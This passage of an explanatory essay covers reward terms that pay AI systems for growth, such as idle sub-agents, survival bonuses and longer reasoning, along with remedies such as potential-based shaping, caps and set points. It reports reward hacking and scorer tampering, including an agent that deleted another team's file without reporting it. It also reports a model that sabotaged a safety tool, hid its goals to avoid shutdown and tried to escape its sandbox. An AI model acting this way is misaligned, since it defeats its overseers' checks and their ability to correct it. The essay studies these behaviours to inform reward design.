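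This makes it hard to choose a fixed reward per sub-agent. On that task, sub-agents added 30 points with one model and 2 points with a later model from the same family. A reward that matched their value for the older model would encourage the newer one to waste money on them.

Sub-agents did have some advantages. In runs of up to 20 hours of agent time, single agents kept making small changes to the same code with little improvement, and teams eventually overtook them at equal cost unless the team's code broke. This was partly because each sub-agent starts with an empty conversation. When the researchers restarted a single agent with an empty conversation, it made faster early progress in every comparison. Teams also split their code into more files and shorter functions, which seemed to help on some tasks.

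### Rewarding only the final answer

*From Delegation to Coordination* shows that a system rewarded only for its final answers can learn to delegate better. During training, a separate model judges whether each sub-agent's report was helpful, neutral or harmful. Training then doesn't discourage helpful reports when the team fails or encourage harmful ones when it succeeds.

This check is stricter than a finish rate because completing a useless subtask gives a sub-agent no special protection. The developers also divide the training signal among the sub-agents so that a larger team doesn't automatically have more influence on what the model learns.

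On BrowseComp, accuracy was 2.49 percentage points higher than when all the agents shared the same credit for the outcome, and there were 24.5 percent fewer critical steps. The system became faster even though its reward did not measure speed. The developers hypothesize that more reliable reports leave less work to repeat.

They didn't compare their method with a reward for starting sub-agents, so the result doesn't show that such a reward is useless. Their model had also learned from worked examples before reinforcement learning, which may have protected it from serial collapse. When Chi and colleagues skipped training on such examples and kept the reward for busy agents, their model learned to start other agents but never had more than one working at a time.

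## What the failures have in common and where the cases differ

Starting idle sub-agents, repeating text and standing still for a thousand steps are easy ways to score well on a growth term. Researchers have seen trained systems do some of these things but have only predicted or calculated the others.

| What the designer pays for | Cheap maximiser | Evidence for it | Has the term helped? | What fixed or limited the problem |
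|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unchanged program | Avoiding anything that might alter the program, even to learn | Argument | There was no task | None tried |
| Time steps spent upright | Standing still | Experiment | Perhaps, with other training methods | Leaving the bonus out of training |
| New screens in a video game | Watching animated water and flowers | Experiment | Yes, with early exploration | A higher threshold for novelty |
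| Progress in learning or compression | Forgetting and relearning; encrypting data and then revealing the key | Experiment on a model that cycled; argument for encryption | Slightly | Subtracting setbacks and testing on a sealed audit |
| Predictive information | Varied, regular movement that does none of the task | Prediction, though final performance suffered in experiments | Yes, faster learning on hard tasks | Lowering the weight over time (recommended afterwards) |
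| Link density | Linking every node to every other | Prediction | Yes, in small evolved controllers | A bonus that could at most double fitness |
| Integrated information, Φ | Large grids of simple gates | Calculation | A simplified version helped evolved controllers | None tried |
| Empowerment | A recorder of the agent's own actions; switches that affect nothing | Calculation | Yes, in simple simulated worlds | Counting only goals that people could reach |
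| Length of reasoning | Repetition | Experiment | Yes, steadier training and better scores | A penalty for repeated text |
| Sub-agents started | Idle sub-agents | Developers' warning, without figures | Probably | Lowering the weight to zero |

Only three of these rows have published evidence of a trained system finding the easy way to maximise its reward on its own: the humanoid stood still, the Pokémon agent watched the flowers, and the language model repeated itself. All three behaviours were close to things the system already did. Encrypting a day's input or building a grid of gates would take a far more capable agent than anyone has trained on such a reward, so the lack of examples is weak evidence about what capable agents would do.

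The table may also overstate how often growth terms fail, because researchers are more likely to write up a surprising failure than a bonus that worked as intended.

### When the best policy changes

Suppose one policy does the task better and earns T₁ from it, while another earns only T₂ but grows more, so that G₂ is greater than G₁. Their total rewards are T₁ + λG₁ and T₂ + λG₂. The policy that grows more has the higher total when

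λ > (T₁ − T₂) / (G₂ − G₁)

The right-hand side is the task reward lost for each unit of growth gained. The limits in the earlier worked examples all follow from this formula:

| Example | Task reward lost | Growth gained | Threshold for λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning robot with modules that take 8 minutes to fit | 14 | 14 | 1 |
| Cleaning robot with empty casings that take 1 minute | 14 | 119 | 0.12 |
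| Survival bonus with a task worth 50 and γ = 0.99 | 50 | 100 | 0.5 |
| Empowered agent in a corridor with seven doors | 50 | 300 | 0.17 |
| 100 trivial sub-agents instead of ten useful ones | 1 | 90 | 0.011 |

The threshold is also lower for harder tasks, because T₁ is the reward the system can expect from honest work. In the last example, a main agent that solves nine problems out of ten has an expected task reward of 0.9, and the threshold is 0.01. On problems that it solves only once in ten attempts, the threshold falls to about 0.001. A weight that is harmless on easy problems can therefore be too large on hard ones, where the language model trained with the cosine reward repeated itself most.

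Systems without a growth term show a similar pattern. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted ways to cheat, such as a hidden file containing the solution, in text-based games and had five language models play them. They made Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses, and two other puzzles by adding disks or shuffles. For most models and games, cheating became more common with each increase in difficulty.

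The formula doesn't explain the humanoid that stood still. Walking for a full episode earns the same survival bonus as standing, so G₂ − G₁ is zero and no weight makes standing the better policy. Training got stuck on standing anyway. A designer therefore has to consider which policies training will pass through as well as which one is best.

Suppose the task reward always lies between 0 and some maximum M, but there is no limit to how much the system can grow. Then for any positive weight λ on growth, no policy is best, because the system can always get a higher total reward by growing further. For any policy, there is another with more than M/λ extra units of growth, which add more than M to its reward. Even if this second policy abandons the task, it loses at most M in task reward, so its total is higher. If M is 1 and λ is 0.001, just over 1,000 extra units of growth are enough.

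Any real system's growth is limited by its time, hardware and skill, all of which may increase after the designer has chosen λ. If developers test a weight with at most 100 sub-agents and later allow 300, the threshold in the last example drops from 0.011 to 0.0034.

### Control, saturation and compounding

In most of the cases, the system can directly change the quantity that earns the reward. A language model can always write another sentence, and a main agent can always start another sub-agent. The Pokémon agent is a partial exception because it couldn't animate the flowers, though it could choose to stay and watch them. A sealed audit works largely because it removes this control.

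Ordinary proxies can have the same weakness. Dharna and colleagues point out that a home robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter might hide things in the wrong cabinets. Self-referential terms are more vulnerable to it because the system can often raise the measure without changing anything outside itself.

Many growth terms also give the same reward for each additional unit, so the thousandth step of survival adds as much as the first, and the hundredth sub-agent as much as the tenth. Capping the reward helps only if the cap is small compared with the task reward at stake. The cosine reward for reasoning length had a cap and still led to repetition, but the largest possible bonus for link density was much smaller than what a controller could gain by doing the task better.

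The most worrying property is compounding, in which growth makes further growth easier, as with the advertising system that displayed popular ads in larger type. Suppose a system of size 1 can abandon a task worth 10 and spend the time growing. It scores higher by doing so if the reward per unit of growth exceeds a threshold, which is 10 divided by the units gained. If it adds 5 percent of its original size on each step, it gains 5 units in 100 steps and 10 in 200, so the threshold falls from 2 to 1. If it adds 5 percent of its *current* size, it gains about 130 units in 100 steps and 17,300 in 200, so the threshold falls from 0.077 to 0.0006.

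None of the experiments in the table clearly showed compounding growth. The closest was the explosive increase in answer length when longer correct answers earned more reward. But that growth came from the training algorithm, and writing one long answer didn't help the model write a longer one. Compounding is mainly a prediction about agents that can acquire money, hardware or influence and use them to get more.

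### What the formal results add

Several mathematical results describe when it is risky to optimise a proxy. They apply to any imperfect reward, including one with a growth term.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In their example, a robot cleans any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values these rooms at 1, 1.5 and 2, but the robot earns 1 for each. This pair is unhackable because the two reward functions never rank two sets of rooms in opposite orders. If the owner valued the kitchen at 3, the pair would be hackable, because the robot would earn more for cleaning the attic and bedroom than for cleaning the kitchen alone, while the owner would prefer the kitchen.

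Even the unhackable pair becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans all three rooms with 30 percent probability and otherwise does nothing. On average, this is worth 1.35 to the owner but earns the robot only 0.9. Cleaning just the attic is worth 1 to both, so the robot earns more by doing that, even though the owner would be better off with the gamble.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is almost unavoidable. If a system can choose any probabilities for its actions, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same value. The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. It also holds for nearly optimal policies alone. If the system has a finite list of policies to choose from, other unhackable pairs always exist.

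Under these conditions, T + λG ranks policies exactly as T does only if the total from G is the same for every policy, like a survival bonus in a task that never ends, or is a rescaled version of the task return. Any other growth term is hackable with respect to the task, however small its weight.

But as Skalse and colleagues stress, a hackable reward doesn't always lead to hacking. At λ = 0.9 the hypothetical cleaning robot's reward is hackable, because it ranks nine clean rooms and two modules above ten clean rooms and no modules, yet the best policy still cleans 14 rooms. A designer needs to know both the threshold and how training behaves to tell whether a growth term will do harm.

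*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why performance on the true objective often rises at first and then falls. It describes a policy by how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The possible policies fill a many-sided solid, and each reward function is a direction in the same space. Training moves the policy roughly in the direction of the proxy until the policy reaches a face of the solid, and then along that face. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, a policy that starts inside the solid improves on both at first. Once it moves along a face, the true reward may fall.

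A simplified example shows this with a growth term. Suppose a system has 60 minutes, a unit of the task takes two minutes, and a unit of growth takes one. With a growth weight of λ = 1, training increases both at the same rate until the hour is full, at 20 units each. After that, the system can earn more reward only by replacing work with growth, so task output falls from 20 to 0. With λ = 0.4, the hour fills at 25 units of the task and 10 of growth, and training then replaces growth with work until the system completes 30 units of the task. The outcome changes at λ = 0.5, the threshold from the formula. Task output rises early in training under both weights, so the designer can't yet tell which is too large.

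Karwowski and colleagues tested randomly generated rewards in small simulated environments. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, the true reward peaked and then fell as training optimized the proxy more strongly. The problem was less severe when agents gave little weight to later rewards, which is also when the survival bonus was less harmful. The researchers also devised a rule for stopping training early. It requires an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The rule prevented every such fall but lost an average of 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment.

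A growth term is easier to handle than most proxies in one respect. If T measures what the designer wants, the designer can record T separately during training and see when it starts to fall. With an ordinary proxy, the designer may have no separate measure of the true objective.

Developers of language models often try to limit the damage from a faulty reward by penalising the model for moving too far from its original version. They measure this distance by KL divergence, which grows as the probabilities the two versions assign to the same text become more different. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this penalty can fail if the reward's error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of very large errors falls more slowly than any exponential.

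Suppose the chance of an error greater than t is 1/t². The model could change so that errors above a million occur once in 100,000 answers. This adds at least 10 to the average reward, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0002 bits, because nearly all answers are as likely as before. If the chance of an error greater than t is e^−t instead, the same change has a KL divergence of about 14 bits. With heavy-tailed errors, a model can get an arbitrarily high reward with almost no penalty, while its answers get no better. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the best policy's true quality rise without limit.

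Kwa and colleagues prove that such bad policies exist, but they don't prove that training will find them. They examined two open-source reward models, and the rewards appeared to be light-tailed. Putting an upper limit on the reward also prevents this failure.

In T + λG, the error is the growth term, λG. A count of tokens or sub-agents with a fixed maximum can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, but compounding growth can be. Suppose an episode has a 10 percent chance of ending at each step. If the system adds 5 percent of its current size per step, about 1 episode in 150 lasts long enough for it to reach ten times its original size. If it instead adds 5 percent of its original size per step, fewer than 1 in 100 million do. The favourable result for light-tailed errors may not apply to growth terms, because work and growth usually compete for the same time and so aren't independent.

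The formal results and the threshold apply to any proxy. Compounding can occur under other rewards, as it did with the ads, but a reward for size or influence directly encourages it. A reward for persistence also favours avoiding shutdown, though whether a trained system would resist shutdown depends on the goals it has learned.

### Does rewarding growth create a desire to grow?

Turner's argument that reward is not the optimisation target applies here too. Training may give a main agent the habit of starting sub-agents without making it want more of them. One possible test is to remove the tool that starts them. An agent with only the habit would work alone, while one that wanted more copies of itself might look for another way to run them. Nobody appears to have tried this with any of the systems in the table.

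The closest evidence comes from models that learned to cheat. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a 2025 study in which Anthropic gave a model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to consider harmful goals and pretend to be aligned, although the researchers had not trained it to deceive anyone. When they asked it to help write code for the safety study itself, it deliberately produced a weaker tool for detecting misalignment. In one sample of its reasoning, it decided to hide its goal of hacking Anthropic's servers because revealing that goal would get it shut down.

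Models became much more misaligned when their training prompts strictly warned against cheating, and much less when the prompts allowed it. The proposed explanation is that a model allowed to cheat doesn't learn to associate cheating with deception and sabotage. If this is right, a growth term in the reward might be less likely to cause misalignment, because a model that grows is doing something its designers openly reward. But a model that has learned what the sub-agent tool is for may still treat starting 100 idle sub-agents as cheating.

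In a later experiment, the effects of cheating spread less widely. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 study in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. The model cheated on many other graded tasks. On alignment tests that didn't involve hacking or grading, it behaved no worse than the regular model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. The researchers could get it to misbehave on such requests by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible.

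In a 2025 experiment by Evans and colleagues, also described by Astral Codex Ten, training a model to write insecure code made it behave immorally in general. Qi and colleagues' model seems to have learned something narrower, which is to do whatever gets a good grade when its work is graded.

That can still be dangerous. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*, a Japanese news report about what appears to be the same experiment, states that Anthropic used 80 real training environments where cheating was possible. In simulations, the trained model tried to escape from its sandbox, attack outside infrastructure and alter its own reward function. It had not behaved similarly before this training.

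A habit learned from a badly designed reward can spread to new situations, and how far it spreads depends on the training. The experiments that showed this rewarded passing tests, not growth. None of the cases that included a reward for growth shows that it created a lasting drive to grow, though researchers looked for one in only a few. The walking robots were too simple for the question to make much sense, and the studies of longer reasoning and sub-agents mainly measured accuracy, length and speed.

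Roth and colleagues tested whether a threat to a model's existence makes it more likely to cheat. In different versions of the prompt, they simply told the model to win, promised rewards and punishments, or said that its existence depended on winning and that it would be replaced if it failed. The differences were small, and Claude and Gemini cheated less under greater pressure. This suggests that survival was not a strong motive for these models in these games. We can't infer from this how a model would behave if its developers had rewarded it for survival in training.

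### How often current models cheat

Tests of cheating don't involve growth terms, but they show how often agents take a shortcut when one is available. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The December 2026 figures below come from the tracker and from a news report about it, Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

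| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating to include tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

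In TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan argues that the cheating rate should be very close to zero because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. Even at a rate of 0.8 percent, an agent with 100 independent opportunities would have a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once. At 4.1 percent, the chance would be over 98 percent.

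Cheating rates depend heavily on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11 percent of the time and Grok 78 percent on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute reported cheating in all of its capability evaluations.

Some apparent cheating may also come from unclear instructions. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra that it was being tested on its ability to play chess. Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games and never disclosed this in its final output. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" that required the model to rely on its own thinking, Astra used the engine in none of five games, and lost. Clear rules worked less well in Roth and colleagues' puzzles,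 where explicitly forbidding hacking reduced it, but the models still cheated some of the time.

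## Ways to use such a term without changing the goal

A designer may want a growth term only because it helps the system learn. The designer can reduce the term's weight to zero during training or test progress on a sealed audit. Another option is to set the rewards so that growth adds nothing to the total, or nothing beyond a limit.

### Paying for growth and charging for it later

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged in any task. The designer chooses a function P, called the potential, which gives each state a number. On every step the system then receives an extra

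F = γP(next state) − P(current state)

where γ is the discount factor. P can measure anything about the state, including the system's own size.

Suppose a system grows from size 1 to size 10, one unit per step, and then shrinks back to 1. This takes 18 steps. With γ = 0.99, the first step up earns 0.98, and the first step down costs 1.09. The discounted total is

(2γ − 1) + γ(3γ − 2) + γ²(4γ − 3) + … + γ¹⁷(γ − 2) = γ¹⁸ − 1

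The 2γ in the first bracket cancels the −2γ from the second, and the same happens at every later step, so only the first and last sizes remain. The total is about −0.17. A system that stays at size 1 for all 18 steps loses 0.01 per step and has exactly the same total.

If the system grows to 10 and stays there, it loses 0.1 on every later step. Over an endless future, its total from the term is −1, the same as under any other policy when the system starts at size 1. Because the term adds the same amount to every policy's return, it can't change which policy is best.

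If the designer rewarded each unit of growth with 1 and ignored shrinking, a system would earn 9 every time it grew by 9 units and shrank back. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, recall a simulated cyclist that was rewarded for moving towards a goal and could collect reward without limit by riding in small circles. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures in reward shaping to rewards that lack the potential form. They also prove that, without further knowledge of the task, a designer can be sure of preserving the best policy only by using the potential form or rescaling the task reward.

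The extra reward can still speed up learning, because the system receives the reward for growing at once and the deductions later. Wiewiora (2003) proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, the extra reward has the same effect as starting training with higher value estimates for states with a higher potential. So the designer is giving the system an initial guess that bigger is better, which experience can correct.

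### Where the guarantee fails

The guarantee can fail when an episode ends. Without discounting, the cleaning robot's reward of λ per module already has the potential form, with P equal to λ times the number of modules. But the shift ends while the robot still has its modules on, so it never loses the reward it got for fitting them. At λ = 1.1, it still gets the most reward by fitting fifteen modules and cleaning nothing.

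The standard solution is to set the potential to zero at the end. The robot then loses 1.1 for each module when the shift ends, and its best policy is again to fit the brush and clean 14 rooms. As *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, each step normally subtracts the potential that the previous step added, but no step follows the last one, so the potential it adds is never subtracted.

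Training programs also often cut episodes off after a fixed number of steps. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) gives the resulting error as γᴴP(final state), where H is the number of steps. At the start of a 1,000-step episode with γ = 0.99, the error is less than a twenty-thousandth of the final potential. But in the last few steps it is close to the full potential, so a system can gain by growing just before the cut-off.

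For tasks that never end, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that the potential has upper and lower limits. Compounding growth violates this condition. A system that grows by 5 percent per step earns about 4 percent of its current size each time, because 0.99 × 1.05 is about 1.04, and later deductions never cancel these rewards. A designer could restore the guarantee by counting size only up to a fixed maximum.

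An experiment with language models shows the practical difference between rewarding the level of a quantity and rewarding a change in it. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, trained a model to teach simulated students, each of whom preferred one of two learning styles. After each turn, a separate model read the conversation and estimated the probability of the student's true style.

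Suppose this probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9 on the first turn and stays there. A reward for the level above 0.5 gives 0.4 on every turn, or 4 over ten turns. A reward for the change gives 0.4 once. Models rewarded for the level learned to prolong their conversations, while models rewarded for the change did not. A language model acting as judge rated conversations from a model trained on one change-based reward as better than those from a model trained on the level 81 percent of the time.

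Wan and colleagues justify the change-based reward with the potential-shaping theorem, but the conversation ends with the potential still high, so the teaching model keeps the 0.4. The reward therefore changes the goal by rewarding the model for learning the student's style before the conversation ends. The researchers wanted that effect, but a designer who used the same reward for size would be rewarding the system for being large at the end.

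### Paying back a curiosity bonus

In the original theorem, P depends only on the current state, but many curiosity bonuses also depend on the past. For example, the Pokémon agent's reward for a new screen depended on which screens it had already seen.

Forbes and colleagues extended the guarantee to bonuses of this kind. The agent receives its bonus as usual until the last step of the episode, when the program subtracts all the bonuses it has given, adjusted for discounting. In a variant, the program subtracts each bonus a fixed number of steps after giving it. Either way, the bonuses add nothing to the total reward, but they can guide the agent until training has taken the later subtraction into account.

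The proof requires that a bonus not depend on what the agent does afterwards. Most curiosity bonuses meet this condition, but most forms of empowerment do not, because they depend partly on future actions.

They tested the method in a small grid world where an agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The bonus for visiting a square shrank with each visit in the same episode, but an agent could still earn more by dawdling on the way to the goal. These are the results from the setting in which the bonus most often made dawdling worthwhile:

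| Bonus | Training steps needed | Average steps to the goal after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never learned | 635 |
| Ordinary | 6.1 million | 62 |
| Paid back at the end | Never learned | 635 |
| Paid back at the end, after subtracting the average bonus | 1.3 million | 51 |
| Paid back ten steps later | 1.2 million | 38 |

In an easier setting, an agent without any bonus learned to reach the goal in about 36 steps, so 38 is close to the best possible. The third row shows that a guarantee about the best policy doesn't ensure that training finds it. Forbes and colleagues suggest that steady positive bonuses followed by one huge penalty teach the agent that the end of an episode is bad, even though the goal is there. Subtracting the average bonus from each one reduces this effect.

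The method did much worse in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with long episodes and very rare rewards. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that agents never scored when the bonus was subtracted at the end, though the researchers ran each version only once. The agents failed because the subtraction is adjusted for discounting, so it grows with the time since the agent received the bonus. With γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 takes a penalty of 2.7 if the agent received it 100 steps earlier, and about 23,000 if the agent received it 1,000 steps earlier.

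Subtracting the bonus one step later worked better, but those agents still scored significantly lower than agents with an ordinary bonus. The researchers also tried reducing the bonus to zero by the halfway point of training. Scores were good at first, then fell rapidly as the bonus approached zero, and never recovered. An agent that still needs the bonus to find rewards can evidently lose much of its skill when the bonus is removed.

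### Making the bonus depend on the task

A designer can also let the bonus count only while it doesn't lower the task reward. In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) require a policy trained with a bonus to earn as much task reward as the best policy trained without one. Nobody knows that best policy in advance, so they train a second policy on the task reward alone and compare the two.

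The policy with the bonus maximises

(1 + α)T + λG

where T is the task reward and G the bonus. The algorithm raises α when this policy earns less task reward than the other one, and lowers it when it earns more. In effect, the weight on the bonus is λ/(1 + α). If the cleaning robot started with λ = 1.1 and could clip on empty casings, α would have to rise to a little over 8 before cleaning became the better policy again.

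Chen and colleagues tested this on 61 Atari games with a novelty bonus. An agent with the ordinary bonus had a 49 percent chance of beating an agent trained on the task reward alone, so the bonus did not help on average. With the constraint, the chance rose to 65 percent. The constrained agent also had a 59 percent chance of beating one whose bonus shrank on a fixed schedule. In most games α rose during training, which reduced the influence of the bonus. In *Carnival* α fell late in training, which strengthened the bonus when a fixed schedule would have reduced it, and the score jumped at the same time.

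The gains were less consistent with a different curiosity bonus. There is also no proof that the method's final policy is the best one for the task, and the constraint doesn't prevent growth that leaves the task reward unreduced. For example, a main agent could solve a problem alone, start 100 idle sub-agents, and still satisfy the constraint. To discourage that, the designer has to include a penalty for computation in T.

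Forbes and colleagues apply a similar condition to individual actions. Their method estimates future task reward and future bonus separately, and changes the bonus only if it would reverse how an action compares with the current policy on task reward. Suppose the current policy is expected to earn 10 points from the task and 3 from the bonus, for a total of 13. An action expected to earn 9 and 6 is worse for the task but has a higher total, so the method cuts its bonus by slightly more than 2. An action expected to earn 11 and 1 is better for the task but has a lower total, so the method raises its bonus by 1 to bring the total to 13.

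In *Montezuma's Revenge*, all the versions of the method that the researchers tried beat the earlier methods that preserve the best policy. A version that phased in the corrections also scored significantly higher than an agent with the ordinary bonus. The proof assumes accurate estimates of future reward, which are hard to get early in training. The researchers tested the method only on this game.

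### Caps and set points

A simpler option is to reward growth only up to a limit. If the cleaning robot receives 1.1 for its first module and nothing for the rest, it fits the brush and cleans 14 rooms. If it is rewarded for up to three modules, it fits three and cleans only 12. In general, if the total growth reward is always between 0 and C, the best policy gives up at most C in task reward.

The cap has to cover the whole episode, because a cap on the reward per step still rewards a system for lasting longer. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes a similar point about bonuses for partial progress, which can favour longer episodes if they are repeated. A one-time bonus can't build up, but it can still change which behaviour scores best.

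A set point goes further and makes too much growth costly. If x is the quantity and x* is its target, the distance from the target is D = |x − x*|, and the reward on each step is

r = D(before) − D(after)

If the target is ten sub-agents, going from four to ten adds 6 to the reward, and going from ten to 100 subtracts 90. As with a learning reward that subtracts setbacks, the system can't gain reward overall by leaving the target and coming back.

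The idea comes from homeostasis, the way an animal keeps its temperature or blood sugar within a healthy range. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews the best-known version, by Keramati and Gutkin, which explains how animals could learn to find food and water because these relieve hunger and thirst. A thirsty animal gains much more from its first drink than from its tenth.

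In 2019 the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots on this principle. They argued that an intelligent machine should have self-preservation as an overarching goal, and that regulating a vulnerable body could give it something like feelings. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) describes simulated agents of this kind, which earn reward for moving their internal state closer to a set point. Their bodies are vulnerable because a poor internal state makes it harder for them to recover, so decline compounds. For example, a robot with a low battery may move too slowly to reach its charger.

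In *Human-Robot Mutual Learning through Affective-Linguistic Interaction and Differential Outcomes Training* (2024), a physical robot called Reachy has needs for food, drink and stimulation, each on a scale from 0 to 1 with a set point of 0.5. It signals whichever need is furthest from its set point, and a person has to learn whether to offer it a toy cookie, a drink or a teddy bear. Reachy's goal is to keep each need at *or above* its set point. This rule sets a minimum but no maximum, so a designer who used it for size would put no limit on growth.

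### Language models with two targets

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models respect set points. The researchers ran ten 100-step text simulations with each of two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. They described the rules in a prompt and showed each model its rewards after every step, but didn't train the models.

In the simplest test, each model had to keep one internal level near a target by choosing how much to eat, while random changes moved the level up or down. Each unit eaten earned 1 point. If the level was more than 10 units from the target, the model lost 10 points per step for each unit of distance. Both models mostly kept the level near the target.

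They did much worse with two independent levels, although each level followed the same kind of rule. In one run, GPT-4o mini behaved sensibly for 41 steps, then began overeating for one of the targets and ended 227 units above it. In another, it ate 15 units, then 20, then 25, and kept increasing the amount with few interruptions. It finished 10,978 units above a target of 100. By then, eating 325 units earned 325 points, while the penalty for being above the target was about 110,000 points on every step.

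Another test had no upper target but had diminishing returns. The model could divide ten units per step between two stores, and each store returned less per unit as it filled. In one run, Claude put everything into one store from the eleventh step onwards and finished with 1,076 units in that store and 154 in the other. By the end, a unit added to the emptier store would have returned almost seven times as much. Telling the models that balancing the stores was beneficial improved their performance but didn't eliminate the problem.

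The models lost reward by doing this, so it isn't reward hacking. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest, among other explanations, that the models may have continued the pattern of their own recent actions or fallen back on an assumption that more is better. The sequence 15, 20, 25 looks like the first. The results show that an agent can understand a limit, respect it for dozens of steps and still far exceed it later. But the researchers report examples without failure rates, and the results don't show how newer models would behave or what would happen if developers used set points in training.

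### Is a set point still a survival motive?

A dismantled robot can't keep its battery charged, so a set point for self-maintenance could act as a survival bonus. Man and Damasio would presumably accept this, since they propose self-preservation as a goal. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) describes a penalty for internal instability that may prevent task success from offsetting serious damage, much as an animal's need to survive overrides other opportunities.

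A set point limits how much the system can gain, but whether it creates a survival motive depends on the reward for being in range. If a robot earns a reward for each step on which its battery is in range, the reward works like a survival bonus. If that reward is large enough, the robot will never finish a task that ends the episode.

If the designer instead gives no reward in range and subtracts reward outside it, a future spent in range is worth zero, the same as being switched off. The robot then has no reason to delay finishing its task or to resist shutdown afterwards. But if its battery is failing and it expects a penalty on every step, it would switch itself off to avoid the penalties, like the ideal agents with negative rewards that Martin and colleagues studied.

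A range also doesn't limit what the robot might do to stay inside it. If the robot has a 1 percent chance per step of losing 10, its expected loss over an endless future is about 10. It would give up nearly that much task reward to remove the risk, perhaps by hoarding batteries or keeping people away from its charger. Unlike a reward for size, this incentive shrinks as the risk falls. The designer can weaken it further by reducing the penalty, but then the robot will also take less care to avoid running out of power during a job.

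## Objectives that give no reward for self-expansion

A designer who doesn't need a system to grow can leave out the growth term and reward only results. The system may still gather resources that help it get those results, as an assistant rewarded for human empowerment might. Some systems also grow in ways that don't help them, even when nobody rewards growth.

### Programs that grow without a reward

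Genetic programming uses a genetic algorithm to evolve computer programs, which can swap pieces with each other. The programs tend to keep getting longer, even if their fitness depends only on how well they do the task. Researchers call this bloat. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (2018) gives the usual definition, "program growth without (significant) return in terms of fitness".

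In *Fitness Causes Bloat*, Langdon and Poli (1997) evolved programs that steer an artificial ant along a trail. They compared runs that favoured fitter programs with runs that ignored fitness, and concluded that selection for fitness caused programs to grow longer. Once evolution has found a good program, most of the new programs that survive are only as good as the old ones. A solution has many more long versions than short ones, so the population drifts towards the long ones.

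For example, suppose a solution needs five instructions in a fixed order, and the language also has an instruction that does nothing. The solution can be written in one way with five instructions, 252 ways with ten and 3,003 ways with fifteen, and all of these versions score the same.

Useless code can also protect a program. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) explains that random changes are more likely to harm a program than improve it, but a change to code that does nothing has no effect. A program padded with such code is therefore more likely to have offspring that still work.

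Most neural networks have a fixed size during training, so they can't bloat in quite this way. But a language model can still accumulate useless text or idle sub-agents, as long as they don't lower its reward. This doesn't have to happen. In *From Delegation to Coordination*, the team of agents trained only on final answers became faster.

### Charging for size

The obvious remedy is to charge for size. *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (2012) gives the standard formula:

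adjusted fitness = fitness − c × size

As with a length penalty, the result depends on the size of the penalty per sub-agent, c. Suppose a main agent receives a reward of 1 for solving a problem. It succeeds 40 percent of the time alone, 80 percent with ten sub-agents and 81 percent with 100. If c is 0.0001, it does best to start all 100, although the last 90 raise its success rate by only one percentage point. If c is 0.05, it does best to work alone, although it then succeeds half as often as it would with ten. If c is 0.01, it does best to start ten.

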